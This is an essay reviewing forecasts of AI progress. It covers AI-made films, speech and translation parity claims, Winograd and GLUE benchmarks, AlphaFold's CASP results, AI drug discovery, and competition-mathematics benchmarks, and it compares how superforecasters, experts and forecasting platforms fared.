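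Most of the later questions are about whole films. In 2023 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting site, asked whether a major streaming service would release an AI-generated film or episode before that September. Its 100 forecasters gave this a final probability of 1%. Marvel's *Secret Invasion* had AI-generated opening credits, but the organisers ruled that these did not count, because the question excluded productions that used AI for only a few scenes. The low forecast was good, although the short deadline made the question easy.

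Longer-range forecasts put a successful AI film around the end of the decade. Metaculus' *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1* (2022) is about reaching the top of a popular streaming service. In October 2025 its median forecast was June 2029, with a 25% chance of a date before late January 2027. Metaculus' *When will AI wholly create an original, critically-acclaimed feature film?* (2023) had a median of July 2030 in March 2025. The community forecast still gave a 4.4% chance to dates before 2024, presumably because some forecasters had not updated their predictions. No well-publicised film had settled either question by December 2026, which is consistent with both medians.

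Early commercial attempts at AI video were poor. At a premiere of AI-made films from the television maker TCL, a 404 Media reporter noticed that characters sometimes changed appearance between shots and that their speech did not always match their lip movements.

Alexander has also asked whether AI will be able to make a full, high-quality film from a prompt by early 2028. In mid-2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch thought a laboratory could plausibly demonstrate such a system within 18 months. A language model would write the script and plan the shots, then use separate models for video, voices and music. But FutureSearch considered it very hard to match a studio film's story, continuity and editing without human help. It also thought companies had more reason to sell tools to filmmakers than to replace them, so such a film might not be made as soon as it became possible.

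It may also be hard to tell how much of a film AI made. An article from Duke University describes a dispute over *Stop! That! Train!* after an early reviewer suspected that some shots were AI-generated. The director, Adam Shankman, replied that AI had conceived none of the shots and that people had made every one. A question about a "wholly AI-generated" film would also be hard to settle if a studio used AI for nearly everything but had people fix a few scenes.

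## Speech recognition, translation and language understanding

The obvious standard for speech recognition and translation is human performance. A system reaches human parity when its error rate, or the score judges give its work, matches that of a chosen group of people on a chosen test. Microsoft announced human parity for telephone speech in October 2016 and for Chinese news translation in March 2018. Both came years before AI researchers had expected machines to manage similar-sounding tasks. Other researchers then showed how much the results depended on which people Microsoft had picked and how it had run the comparison.

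### Telephone speech

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Microsoft used two standard sets of recorded phone calls: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. The CallHome calls are harder for both people and machines to transcribe.

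Researchers had long quoted a human error rate of 4% on such calls. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced that number to a "personal communication" and measured the rate themselves. Microsoft already sent recordings to a transcription company every week, and one week they included the test calls without saying so. One transcriber typed up each call and a second corrected it. Microsoft's system, which combined several neural networks, made slightly fewer errors than the transcribers on both sets of calls. Each set has over 21,000 words, and the difference on Switchboard was about 20 words.

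IBM doubted Microsoft's figures for human error and hired its own transcribers. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), three people transcribed the calls independently, listening three or four times, and a senior transcriber then checked their work. The best of the three made far fewer errors on CallHome than Microsoft's transcribers had.

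| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Saon and colleagues concluded that IBM's system was better than Microsoft's but had not reached human parity. They thought parity was within reach on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome. Switchboard was easier for machines than it looked, because 36 of the 40 test speakers also appeared in the training recordings.

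Both human figures are valid. Microsoft measured professionals working at their normal pace, which is what a paying customer would get, while IBM used the best of three people who took unusual care. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work on similar calls in which very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1–4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%. The same system can therefore match humans or fall well short of them, depending on how carefully the humans work. In August 2017, Microsoft reduced its error rate on Switchboard, the easier set, to 5.1%, matching IBM's best transcriber.

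### Chinese news

Translation is harder to score, because a sentence can have several good translations. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) therefore used ratings from bilingual crowd workers. A worker saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and used a slider to rate from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The researchers included deliberately damaged translations to catch workers who weren't paying attention.

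Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, compared with 68.5 for a set of professional translations and 54.1 for Google's public translation service. Hassan and colleagues had defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the human and machine scores, so they announced that their system had reached it. A weakness of this definition is that a less sensitive test is more likely to find no difference. Hassan and colleagues did say that the result might not apply to other languages or kinds of text, and that the system still made mistakes.

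Other companies also made big claims. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) lists Google's 2016 paper on "bridging the gap" between human and machine translation and an announcement by the translation company SDL that it had "cracked" Russian-to-English.

Microsoft released its data, which let others rerun the comparison. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk suspected that judging one sentence at a time hid the machine's mistakes. For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), they asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions of single sentences and of whole articles. On single sentences, the translators picked the machine's version as more accurate 50% of the time and the human's 41%, a difference small enough to be chance. On whole articles, they picked the machine's 37% of the time and the human's 52%. Judges who see only one sentence can't notice when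 a translation is inconsistent. In one article, the machine gave an app three different names, including "Twitter Move Car", while the human always called it "WeChat Move the Car".

The source text also favoured the machine. Half of the Chinese sentences in the test had been translated from English for an earlier contest. Translated text tends to be simpler and to use fewer different words, so it is easier for a machine to translate. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) analysed the two halves separately. They found that the human translations were significantly better on sentences first written in Chinese, while the machine was slightly but not significantly better on the rest.

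The choice of judges also mattered. In the same study, two professional translators clearly preferred the human translations of the original Chinese sentences, while three language-technology researchers showed no significant preference. One author then counted mistakes in 150 sentences without knowing who had translated them. The machine made at least one mistake in 118 of them and the professional in 81.

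These re-analyses used few judges, only one for the error count, and covered a single language pair, but results from a larger contest were later consistent with them. At the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an English-to-Czech system scored higher than the human translation. The next year, the organisers used only texts originally written in English and let judges see whole documents, and human translation scored higher than the same system.

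Whether a machine reached human parity could also depend on which professional translation it was compared with. Läubli and colleagues bought a second translation from another company, whose editors had revised it heavily to make the English flow. Translators did not find it significantly more accurate than the machine's version.

### What researchers had forecast

The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers closed in June, four months before Microsoft's speech announcement. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording of the tasks. The speech task required a system to transcribe speech in a variety of accents in a noisy environment as well as a typical person can. The translation task required it to match someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating, for most types of text and most popular languages, including Czech, Chinese and Arabic.

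Respondents who answered with dates expected translation before transcription. They gave translation a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within seven, compared with five and ten years for transcription. The other respondents, who gave probabilities, thought transcription was more likely within ten years, at 65% compared with 50% for translation. When Grace and colleagues combined the two groups, transcription reached a 50% chance at 7.8 years and translation at 8. Only 33 people answered about transcription and 42 about translation, so the order is uncertain.

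| Task | Even odds, from those giving dates | Even odds, both groups combined | Microsoft's announcement | When the survey's task was fairly met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Mid-2026 | Early 2024 | October 2016 | Between late 2022 and 2024 |
| Translation | Mid-2023 | Mid-2024 | March 2018 | By 2024 |

The abilities that respondents had in mind arrived about when they expected, or a little sooner. Microsoft announced its results before the dates to which respondents gave a 10% chance, so both forecasts would have been bad misses if those results had met the survey's criteria. However, Microsoft's tests were narrower than the survey questions, which covered transcribing speech in noisy rooms with different accents and translating most types of text. Switchboard doesn't include those speech conditions, and the translation test used only one set of news articles.

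Levermore judged that AI had reached the transcription milestone by February 2023. OpenAI had released a speech recogniser called Whisper the previous September and described its English transcription as close to professional accuracy, a higher standard than the survey's typical person. In 2024 the phoneticians Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff compared British listeners with several recognisers on speech masked by noise. The largest version of Whisper beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it roughly matched them. The evidence on accents is thinner. One could still argue for a later date, but the forecast from respondents who gave dates now looks a few years too late, and the combined forecast looks about right.

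The translation milestone is harder to date. The re-analyses of Microsoft's result compared the machine with professionals, but the survey's standard was amateur translation. Hassan and colleagues had found their system significantly better than crowd-sourced translations by non-professionals, so it may already have met that standard for Chinese news in 2018. It was unclear how soon other languages and kinds of text would follow. Levermore judged in February 2023 that AI had not yet reached the milestone, though others disagreed.

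By 2024 the case was much stronger. At that year's WMT contest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, was among the top systems for nine of the eleven language pairs, on texts that included news, fiction and social media posts. The organisers still didn't consider machine translation solved, but they were comparing it with professional work. Arabic was not among the languages, and no well-known test has compared AI with bilingual amateurs across everything the survey listed. Choosing 2024 is therefore a judgement, and 2023 would also be reasonable.

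Loose summaries also misrepresented the forecasters' predictions. In the abstract of their paper, Grace and colleagues write that researchers predict AI will "outperform humans" at translating languages by 2024, but they do not mention that the comparison was with amateur translators.

### Winograd schemas

Transcribing or translating a sentence doesn't prove that a machine understands it. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of understanding called the Winograd Schema Challenge. In a typical question, the program must say what "it" refers to in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. People find this easy because they know how objects fit into containers. Levesque hoped that a program couldn't answer correctly using word statistics alone, since the two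 sentences are nearly identical.

The first contest took place in 2016. The best program got 58% of the questions right, compared with about half for guessing, and it needed 90% to win the $25,000 prize. Metaculus then asked how programs would do in the next contest. According to the Metaculus essay on AI milestones, the community did not expect dramatic progress. The organisers cancelled the contest, which voided the question. Forecasters then expected significant progress in the following year's contest, but the organisers cancelled that one too.

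Nobody can score these two forecasts, so any tally of resolved questions leaves them out, even though the technology arrived. In 2019, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI reported a program that got 90% on a standard set of Winograd schemas. The essay's guess that contests in 2019 and 2020 would not have surprised forecasters is plausible for the second question, but the first, more cautious forecast might have looked worse.

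The Allen Institute researchers doubted that their program had acquired common sense. They suspected that programs were exploiting accidental patterns in the wording, so they wrote a much larger set of similar problems and filtered out those with obvious giveaways. The best program scored 79% on this set, while people scored 94%.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

In April 2018, a team led from New York University released GLUE, intended as a broader test of language understanding. It averages scores on nine tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or whether two questions mean the same thing. One task uses Winograd schemas. The team took the low scores of its own best model as a sign that the field needed better general-purpose methods, but did not predict when a model would match human performance.

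Six months later Google introduced BERT, a neural network that learns from a huge amount of ordinary text by filling in missing words, then trains briefly on each task. BERT raised the best GLUE score to about 80. Crowd workers with a little practice averaged 87.1, and systems passed that score in June 2019, 14 months after GLUE's release.

Much the same team that built GLUE released a harder replacement, SuperGLUE, in May 2019. BERT scored about 20 points below the human average of 89.8 on its eight tasks, and the designers expected that closing the gap would take substantial innovation in several core areas of machine learning. Google's T5 reached 88.9 that October, mostly by applying BERT's general approach on a much larger scale. In January 2021, 20 months after the benchmark's release, systems from Microsoft and Google both passed the human score.

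The designers of both benchmarks seem to have underestimated how much existing methods would improve with more computing power and text. But the human baselines again came from crowd workers, and the systems had trained on thousands of examples of some tasks. A model could exceed these baselines and still be unable to answer a question about law or follow the plot of a long story. By 2021 researchers were building tests for those weaknesses, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. This time forecasters made numerical predictions of the scores.

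## Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape is much harder. Laboratories use X-rays, electron microscopes or magnetic resonance, which can take years and hundreds of thousands of dollars for one protein, according to MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020). Researchers had therefore spent decades trying to calculate the shape from the order of the amino acids. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 did this about as accurately as laboratory methods for most of the proteins in a blind test. One specialist had not expected that until the late 2020s.

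### CASP and its scores

The blind test is CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest that John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded in 1994. Every two years, laboratories that are about to determine a protein's structure give the organisers its amino acid sequence. Teams submit their predicted structures before the real one is public, and independent assessors compare the two. The answers therefore cannot be in a program's training data, as people often worry they are with other benchmarks.

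CASP's main score, the global distance test (GDT), runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one and find the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom. The score is the average of the four percentages, so a model with 60%, 85%, 95% and 100% gets 85.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who builds prediction programs, gives a rough guide to the scale in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). Random predictions score about 20, a model with roughly the right overall shape gets about 50, and an accurate overall shape gets about 70. Scores rise above 90 only when the small details are right too. Above 90, the remaining differences are about as large as the errors in the experiments, according to the contest's press notes, quoted in the International Union of Crystallography's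 *DeepMind and CASP14*. A score of 100 is therefore not a realistic target.

The hardest targets are proteins with no similar known structure to copy from. CASP calls this category free modelling, and most of the forecasts below apply to it.

### From stagnation to AlphaFold

For about ten years before 2012, the best scores on the hardest targets barely changed. Progress resumed when researchers learned to get clues about a protein's structure from its evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often leads to a compensating mutation in the other. A program can compare the same protein across many species and find the pairs that change together, which are probably close in space. The method helped little in 2014, because most of the hard targets had too few known relatives, but it worked well in 2016.

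DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018, at CASP13, and won the free modelling category. The blog post *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018) put the best average score at about 58, up from about 40 two years earlier. *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018) called this roughly "two CASPs in one" because the gain was almost twice the recent rate of improvement. AlQuraishi also pointed out that the gain from 2014 to 2016 had been about as large but had produced few headlines.

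The first AlphaFold worked in two separate stages. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, by Senior, Evans and colleagues, describes how a neural network first predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids, giving a probability for every range of distances for each pair. The program then turned these probabilities into a formula whose value was lowest when the chain matched them, and adjusted the chain step by step to reduce that value. The network never learned from errors in the finished shape, because the folding happened after it had made its predictions.

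AlphaFold 2 was an almost entirely new system. Earlier programs had reduced the related protein sequences to statistics about which pairs of amino acids change together. AlphaFold 2 worked on the sequences themselves, alternating between them and its developing estimate of the structure. It then predicted the three-dimensional positions of the atoms directly, which avoided the problem that distances predicted separately may not fit any real shape. DeepMind trained the whole network together, so it could use errors in the final structure to adjust any part of the network.

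At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 over all targets and 87 on the hardest ones. It produced the best model for 88 of 97 targets, compared with about a third for the first AlphaFold. Only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70, and three of those were for parts of larger complexes, which it was not built to handle. The organisers found that year's proteins harder than those in the previous few rounds, although AlQuraishi had wondered whether they were unusually easy.

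### What biologists had expected

Forecasters collected few numerical predictions about this problem in advance. The 2016 survey of AI researchers did not include it among its 32 tasks. The best evidence comes from AlQuraishi's two essays, so it reflects the view of one well-informed person.

Shortly before the 2018 results, he and some colleagues thought a method by the computer scientist Jinbo Xu would win. Xu had also switched to predicting distances, but his program kept only the most likely distance for each pair, while AlphaFold used all the probabilities.

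After DeepMind's win, AlQuraishi wrote that if progress continued at AlphaFold's pace, the average score on hard targets might reach about 85 in four years, and the problem of predicting a protein's overall shape could then be called solved. He saw no particular reason to expect this without new ideas. New protein structures weren't appearing any faster, so waiting for more data would not be enough to improve the programs. He suspected that people had left the conference "a bit too optimistic", since DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

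| AlQuraishi's expectation | Expected date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Average of about 85 on hard targets, if the trend continued | 2022 | Median of 87 in 2020 |
| Median error of 4 ångströms | 2022 | 1.6 ångströms in 2020 |
| Scores above 90 for most targets | Late 2020s | 2020 |

Progress came about two years sooner than the trend line predicted, and the fine details came seven or more years sooner than he had expected. He published the trend line in 2018 but described his expectation for the details only after seeing AlphaFold 2's results, so he may remember the contrast as greater than it was. Even when he heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed a median of about 80. He wrote in the later essay, "Never in my life had I expected to see a scientific advance so rapid."

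He compared it to achieving 2020's image recognition accuracy in 2012, the year of AlexNet. His forecast of a 4-ångström error by 2022 still looked about right for the second-best team. As with Go, a forecaster could judge the rest of the field well and still be far off because of one company.

### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus asked whether there would be a breakthrough in predicting protein structure before 2031, with a GDT score of 90 as the threshold. The 2022 essay on Metaculus' AI milestones reported that forecasters considered this almost certain, and a later listing on the site put the probability at 99%. The essay concluded that protein folding had not surprised the community, because AlphaFold had already produced notable results by the time anyone asked the question.

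The essay's forecast is weak evidence that forecasters saw AlphaFold coming, because it was made after the main news and the essay gives no earlier forecast to compare it with. AlQuraishi's 2018 essay is more useful, since he wrote it between AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2. The question also stayed open after CASP14, even though AlphaFold 2's overall median was above 90, because the later essay used the figure for hard targets, which was 87, three points short of 90.

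Forecasters then became too confident in DeepMind. In December 2021 Metaculus opened a question on who would win the next contest, and the community put a 90% chance on a company owned by Alphabet, the parent of Google and DeepMind (Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021)). DeepMind did not enter, and the question resolved as no, giving the community a Brier score of 0.81. A separate essay on Metaculus had put the chance at only 40%, which would score 0.16. Its author thought an Alphabet entry would probably win, but that the company might not compete now that it was turning to drug discovery. Teams using methods built around AlphaFold 2 did very well in the contest, so the community had probably misjudged the company's plans rather than its technology.

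### Whether the problem was solved

When the 2020 results came out, DeepMind (2020) announced that CASP's organisers had recognised AlphaFold as a solution to the 50-year-old protein folding problem. Moult was slightly more careful, saying in Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* that "in some sense the problem is solved."

AlQuraishi agreed that the problem was solved, but he defined it more narrowly. AlphaFold 2 could reliably predict the stable shape of an ordinary single protein chain if it had related sequences to work from. He argued that nobody had known before whether this was possible, or whether it would take a year or a century. He thought the remaining work was mostly engineering, which might take more effort than everything before it, but competent people would know what to do. He also wished that he, DeepMind and the organisers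 had never used the word "solved", because it had only made people angry.

Some object to calling protein folding "solved" because the term covers several problems. One is how a chain gets into its final shape, a physical process that AlphaFold 2 does not simulate. Others are how proteins fit together, how they change shape as they work, and how they behave with metals or drugs attached. AlQuraishi accepted all of these gaps. He disagreed with the sceptics mostly about whether a solution has to cover the difficult exceptions. The Metaculus essay on the 2022 contest draws a comparison with the human genome, which scientists declared complete in 2003 while others worked on the difficult regions until 2021.

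Later contests support the claim for single proteins. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, found almost no improvement between 2022 and 2024, which they think is because most predictions already match the experimental structures to within experimental error. Large proteins are still harder to predict, but for three targets in 2024, an assessor could use the predictions to suggest corrections to the experimental structures. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls predicting the folds of single domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins, "nearly solved".

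### Complexes, moving proteins and RNA

Many proteins work only when joined to others in complexes. In 2020 AlQuraishi predicted that moving from single proteins to complexes would be easier than the advance AlphaFold 2 had just made. The prediction has held up fairly well. Accuracy on complexes rose greatly in 2022, after teams adapted AlphaFold 2 to them. By 2024 the best models averaged about 0.8 out of 1 on a measure of how well they predicted contacts between chains. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the experimental limit for this score is probably higher.

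The main exception is antibodies, which are very important in medicine. An antibody and its target usually have not evolved together, so the programs lack the paired mutations that help them in other cases. One team got impressive results in 2024 by combining AlphaFold with an older physics-based method, but scores were still poor for three of the eight antibody-target pairs.

Researchers were too hopeful about RNA, a molecule related to DNA that also folds into complicated shapes. The organisers added it to CASP in 2022, hoping that the methods that had worked for proteins would also work for RNA. In 2024, almost all predictions for the 42 RNA targets were inaccurate unless a similar structure was already known, and deep learning still did no better than traditional methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect the main reason is that far fewer known structures are available for training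 for RNA than for proteins. The contest's website, CASP (2026), contrasts these results with claims that deep learning had solved the problem.

Predicting how proteins move between shapes is also difficult. The 2024 contest had only a few such targets, but results were generally poor when the programs had no similar structure to use as a template. AlQuraishi had acknowledged that this might be more than an engineering problem. He declined to predict when the folding process itself would be understood, saying it could take 5, 10 or 100 years.

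These expectations are harder to score than those from 2018 because most have no dates. However, the organisers saw signs of a plateau in the 2024 results. They designed the 2026 contest around areas where prediction remained weak, including antibodies, RNA, moving proteins and the small molecules used as drugs.

### Drug discovery

Much of the public excitement in 2020 was about new medicines. AlQuraishi expected little change in the short term, because a protein's structure helps at an early stage of drug development and most of the cost comes later. Investors were more hopeful, and by September 2025 they had put more than $18 billion into over 200 companies using AI to develop drugs, and 75 drugs or vaccines had entered trials, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). Funding was falling by then, and Recursion, one of the best-known companies,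 had shelved three of its candidates. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reported that, as of July 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any AI-discovered drug.

Anyone who expected AI-discovered drugs on the market within five years of AlphaFold 2 was too optimistic. But the lack of approvals is weak evidence about whether the technology helps, because successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from the start of human trials to approval between 2011 and 2020. At that pace, a drug that entered trials when DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code in July 2021 would be approved around the start of 2032.

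Trial results so far are mixed. In a 2024 study by Boston Consulting Group, 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase I, which mainly tests safety, compared with about 40–65% historically. In Phase II, which tests whether a drug seems to work, about 40% succeeded, similar to other drugs. If AI-discovered drugs also pass Phase III at the usual rate of 58%, roughly one in five that start trials will get through all three phases, compared with between one in eleven and one in seven historically. However, the sample was small, as only 24 molecules had completed Phase I.

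The most precise forecasts come from LEAP, a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked what share of US sales of recently approved drugs would come from AI-discovered ones. A drug counts as recently approved if the FDA approved it in the year in question or the year before. It counts as AI-discovered if its development made significant use of AI in a way that probably wouldn't have happened without techniques developed after 2022.

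The median expert forecast was 1.6% for 2027, 5% for 2030 and 25% for 2040. The public's median was higher for 2027, at 2.5%, but lower for 2040, at 15%. Superforecasters gave 45% for 2040, and this was the only topic on which they expected meaningfully more from AI than the experts did. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter expecting 10% or less and another quarter expecting 50% or more.

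Some of the reasoning behind these numbers was shaky. One panellist claimed that 9% of drugs entering trials were AI-discovered, and concluded that slightly more than 9% of new drugs would be AI-discovered ten years later. The panellist may have misread the background notes given to panellists, where 9% was the share of about 160 AI drug programmes that had reached trials.

The 2027 forecast will probably be resolved first. Only drugs approved in 2026 or 2027 will count, and a new drug typically earns only 20% of its peak annual sales in its first year, so the result could easily be zero. That would be lower than the median expert forecast but not a serious error, since the typical expert gave about a 25% chance that the share would be roughly zero. The result may also depend on the panel of specialists who will settle unclear cases, because drug companies don't fully disclose how they use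 AI.

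## Competition mathematics, from the MATH benchmark to Olympiad gold

Forecasts about competition mathematics are much better documented than those about protein structure prediction, for which hardly anyone gave numbers before AlphaFold. Since 2021, several groups of forecasters have recorded probabilities for specific mathematics results, and most expected far too little progress. In the first year of the best-known forecasting contest, the top score on the MATH benchmark was four times the forecast. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a result that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance three years earlier.

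### The first year of Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt's own research group created MATH, the set of competition problems. A program has to produce the answer instead of choosing from a list, so guessing rarely works. At least one person told the group that the benchmark was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do, and Steinhardt had worried about this too. In August 2021 the best program got 6.9% right. Steinhardt estimated that experts would get about 90% and most people less than half.

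The Hypermind contest he commissioned that month covered each June from 2022 to 2025. Besides MATH, it included MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and Something Something v2, in which a program identifies what people are doing in short videos. It also included adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests a program's robustness using pictures subtly altered to fool it. More of the prize money went to the later years.

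| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The video and robustness results were within the range forecasters had considered plausible, but the MATH and MMLU results were far into the upper tails of the forecasters' distributions.

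The MATH score came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. It wrote out many step-by-step solutions to each problem and gave the answer that came up most often. Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due, and Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. The previous best score was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the 12.7% forecast would have been slightly too optimistic.

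So the 2022 score alone is weak evidence of how good the forecasters were. Their forecast for 2025 is better evidence, because they expected a score of just over 50% by then and AI had almost reached it in 2022. That would still be true if the 2022 result had come a day later.

Hypermind's limit on how wide a distribution could be doesn't explain the miss on MATH either. Eli Lifland, who had complained about the limit, hadn't used the full width allowed on that question. He later estimated a 90% chance that the result would have exceeded his 95th percentile even if he could have drawn any curve. On MMLU, he estimated a 40% chance that the limit had made the difference between a hit and a miss.

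The Samotsvety forecasting group, which Steinhardt paid separately, had no such limit. Its members, some of the most respected forecasters, predicted the MATH score for 2026. They gave about a three-in-four chance that AI would still be below 50.3%, the score Minerva reached in 2022.

One reader of Steinhardt's results argued that the forecasters should at least have been less confident. Researchers had tried only a couple of models on MATH, so the low scores might have meant that nobody had made a serious attempt yet. On LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. The reader admitted to making this argument in hindsight, but it is a good one, because a forecaster could have looked up what usually happens to a new benchmark in its first year without knowing anything about Minerva.

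Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse than Hypermind. He had no formal forecasts to prove it, but he considered himself more optimistic than most of his colleagues, and the prediction of over 50% by 2025 had surprised even him. In 2021, his student Alexander Wei predicted a score of 30% on MATH by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. In July 2025, Wei, by then at OpenAI, announced that its model had reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad.

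### The second year

Steinhardt's own forecasts for June 2023 held up well. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. He also got most of the reasons for the improvement right.

The figure of 69.6% depends on the contest's rules. It came from an OpenAI paper, for a version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics. The same paper described a better way of choosing among many solutions, which added about ten points but didn't count because its training data broke the rules. With those ten points, the result would probably have been above Steinhardt's median instead of below it. A few weeks after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3%. That would not have counted either, because the contest banned calculators. A model that can run code could solve many of these problems by trying a thousand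 possible answers until one works.

Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. In July 2022, their median forecast for the following year was 72.5%. Steinhardt said publicly that this looked too low, since combining the strengths of two existing systems should already give 74.2%. The forecasters had until mid-August to revise it, but the result was still far outside their range. They did well on MATH, where their distribution was narrower than Steinhardt's and still contained the result.

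Some people knew GPT-4's MMLU score before the public did. One of them, who took part in both Hypermind and the XPT, had learned it months early and stayed out of the MMLU questions. As with AlphaGo and AlphaStar, outside forecasters were partly predicting something that had already happened.

Steinhardt ranked the groups as follows:

1. Metaculus, and Steinhardt himself, at about the same level
2. the AI experts in the XPT
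3. the superforecasters in the XPT
4. Hypermind

He had to rank the XPT groups indirectly, because the tournament had asked about 2024 and not 2023. He used the latest Metaculus forecasts in place of the actual 2024 scores. Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would be above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would be above the experts'. For MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%. For a well-calibrated group, each of these chances would be about 5%. This is a reasonable way to compare the two XPT groups, but the full ranking is based on two benchmarks, and Steinhardt included his own forecasts in it.

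Sarma and colleagues say that in the second year machine learning researchers became better calibrated while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. This is fair to the superforecasters, but the claim about researchers is less well supported, because Steinhardt had only their informal remarks as evidence in the first year.

### What the XPT participants expected

The XPT allows a more direct comparison, because superforecasters and experts answered the same questions over the same months. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and could earn money for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts reverse the two numbers. The groups were close enough in size that this discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison.

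In September 2025 the tournament's organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, published a study of its accuracy, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the 38 resolved questions were about AI's results in mathematics and language. For these, the study gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened. QuALITY, in the third row, is the set of questions about long passages.

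| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts were more accurate on every row, but they too gave each of the four outcomes less than a 50% chance. These misses are weaker evidence than four unrelated ones would be, because better language models drove all four results.

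The experts' lead on AI did not extend to the tournament as a whole. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be chance. The climate questions help explain why. Experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected far too much carbon capture, and the experts' forecast was nearly twice as high as the superforecasters'. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about technology in their own fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

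The experts were also an unusual sample. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. According to another comment, which quotes the tournament report, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about advanced AI, and those who do may expect faster progress than the average researcher does. The experts' better scores therefore don't show that AI researchers in general would have beaten the superforecasters.

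The study also compared participants with two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters, whether experts or superforecasters, did not beat either rule. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

The rules did well partly because many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have worked very badly for forecasting MATH scores. The result is a fair warning about forecasters' skill in general, but it is much less useful for deciding how to forecast AI.

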